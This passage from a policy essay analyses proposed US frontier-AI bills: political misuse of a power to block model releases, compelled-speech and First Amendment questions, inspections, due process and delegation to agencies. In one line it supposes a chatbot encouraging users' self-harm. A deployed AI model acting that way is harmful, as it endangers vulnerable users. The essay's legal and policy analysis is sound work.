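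In 2025 Congress acted on at least one present harm by passing a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. The July FRONTIER Act would let states keep rules that protect children from AI systems. Many of the Act's duties need different experts from those who would write rules on child safety or employment, and some would also help with present harms. For example, an inspector with access to a company's records might find evidence that a chatbot was encouraging self-harm. The Act would not require a report because too few people were at risk, but Congress could let the inspector pass the evidence to the agencies that handle such cases.

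### Political misuse of a power to block models

A president who can stop the release of a model has power over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and over a source of information that millions of people use. The president might use that power to punish a critic or help a friend. A private threat would often be enough, because a company that expects a suspension may change its product or stop criticizing the government.

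This worry has some basis in recent events. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public position. In April, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend a related designation. In his September posts, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

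The same events are also an argument for a statute, because Trump put pressure on Anthropic without one. Congress can set conditions on a power written into law much more easily than on informal pressure such as a phone call. Amodei wants any blocking power to cover only four specific risks and to include protection against political favoritism.

The July text from the U.S. House has some protection of this kind. At a hearing, the commerce secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind a provisional order. The secretary would also have to lift an order once the danger had passed, and report to four congressional committees at least twice a year.

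Before a final order, a court could hear a claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. However, the bill does not clearly preserve a claim like Anthropic's, that the secretary used a valid power to punish a company for its speech. Judges are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to shut out constitutional claims, so one might hear the case anyway, but a developer could not count on that during a 45-day suspension.

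Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the statute. It should also forbid the secretary from considering a developer's politics or the political views in a model's answers. The June draft would at least have ordered a study of government pressure on AI companies, but the July FRONTIER Act contains nothing similar.

### Compelled speech

Even if Congress passes a federal safety statute for frontier AI despite these objections, a court could still strike it down. No such statute exists, so no court has ruled on one, and both sides have to argue from cases about other subjects. Matt Schruers of CCIA has warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge," according to Broadband Breakfast.

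The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government may usually make a business disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject.

Most of the FRONTIER Act's transparency report would be safe from a First Amendment challenge, since a release date or a list of languages is plainly factual. A risk assessment is closer to an opinion. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a requirement that online companies assess and report the risk that children would see harmful material. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech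 and disinformation. In November 2025, it temporarily blocked a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks, but not one on reporting greenhouse gas emissions.

AI companies have started to make similar claims. In December 2025, xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March to suspend the law while the case continued.

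Congress would have a good reply to a challenge against the FRONTIER Act. The two laws that the Ninth Circuit ruled against in 2024 concerned mostly legal speech, while this Act concerns weapons, hacking and models that escape control. Congress could make the Act easier to defend by requiring companies to publish which tests they ran and the results, and to send their predictions about catastrophe only to the regulator.

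### Are AI models a form of speech?

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules that restricted posting encryption software online, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did when run.

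Model weights look more like the DVD program, since people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. A chatbot's answers are a harder case because they are made of words, and people have a right to receive information as well as to express it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, though other judges may disagree.

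If the First Amendment protects a model's answers, an order that stops the model from discussing how to make viruses more dangerous restricts speech because of its subject. Courts usually apply a very demanding test to such restrictions, but the government can pass it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even about peaceful activities. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court applied a less demanding test because the government's main concern was Chinese access to Americans' data. It also gave considerable weight to the government's judgment about national security.

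Licensing is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it stops speech before it occurs, which courts are especially reluctant to allow. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The Supreme Court has also required film censors to decide quickly and go to court to defend a ban. If judges treated model releases the same way, the MONITOR Act would need short deadlines and fast court review. Limiting licensing to models that had shown a dangerous capability in a test would also help.

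### Inspections and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment problem with resident evaluators also applies to the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers. A company might argue that the amendment restricts the verifiers because federal law forces the company to let them in. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1989, when it treated drug tests that private railroads conducted under federal rules as government searches. The government could answer that an AI company chooses its own verifier and can negotiate some of the terms.

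In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring hotels to show guest records to the police on demand. Owners could be jailed for refusing, and the Court objected that they had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The July FRONTIER Act likewise gives a developer no special way to contest a verifier's request, and refusing access could bring fines of $1 million a day. As a precaution, Congress could let the developer take a disputed request to a judge within a few days and suspend the fines until the judge decides. The developer would have to preserve the records in the meantime.

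NetChoice objected that sharing data under the June draft could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" at risk. The Constitution also provides some protection, because the government must pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such property can include trade secrets. Letting an inspector read a secret is much less likely to count as a taking than publishing it after promising confidentiality. The redactions permitted in the July bill would therefore help the bill in court, whatever their drawbacks.

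### Emergency orders and due process

Due process requires the government to use fair procedures before, or sometimes soon after, it takes away someone's property or freedom. Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how urgently the government needs to act.

The government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close a mine that posed an imminent danger. In 1988, it upheld the suspension of an indicted bank official under a law that allowed up to 90 days before a decision. Provisional orders under the July FRONTIER Act last at most 45 days, so their timing would probably satisfy due process.

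The bar on early court review is more doubtful. Under the mining law in *Hodel*, an operator could ask for temporary relief, receive an answer within five days and then go to court. An AI developer could lose 45 days of revenue without a judge hearing its case. The government could argue that the developer gets an administrative hearing, and that a dangerous model might do far more damage in 45 days than an unsafe mine. A judge might accept this, but Congress has little reason to take that risk. The quick judicial review suggested earlier would make the power easier to defend and address the worry about political misuse.

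### Leaving standards to an agency

Congress cannot write every safety test into a statute, so it would have to leave some to an agency. Because Congress cannot hand over its lawmaking power, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied this rule generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding by 6 to 3 a program that makes phone companies pay for service in poor and rural areas. The Federal Communications Commission decides how much they pay, using estimates from a private company.

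That decision also supports the FRONTIER Act's use of verifiers, since the court approved the private company's role partly because the commission kept control. Verifiers would recommend fixes and report problems, but only the government could fine a developer or suspend a model. The Act's standard, that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, is probably definite enough to be constitutional, even though nobody knows how to measure it.

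A more practical danger is that courts will read the agency's powers narrowly. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading, although Congress may still expressly leave a choice to the agency. The court has also required clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic importance. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs.

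Bullock relied on this trend when he criticized the June draft's weak enforcement provisions. He thought the regulator might be able to use its general rulemaking power to make companies fix inadequate safeguards, but he expected courts to be skeptical. For the same reason, courts might not let the under secretary use the July bill's power over safety frameworks to set a maximum acceptable risk.

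The SAFE AI Act is more explicit, since it would let CAISI require companies to follow limits on how fast capabilities grow. A court that objected to this power could hardly say that Congress had not mentioned it. If Congress wants an agency to set safety limits, block releases or slow development, it should name each power in the statute and specify when the agency may use it.
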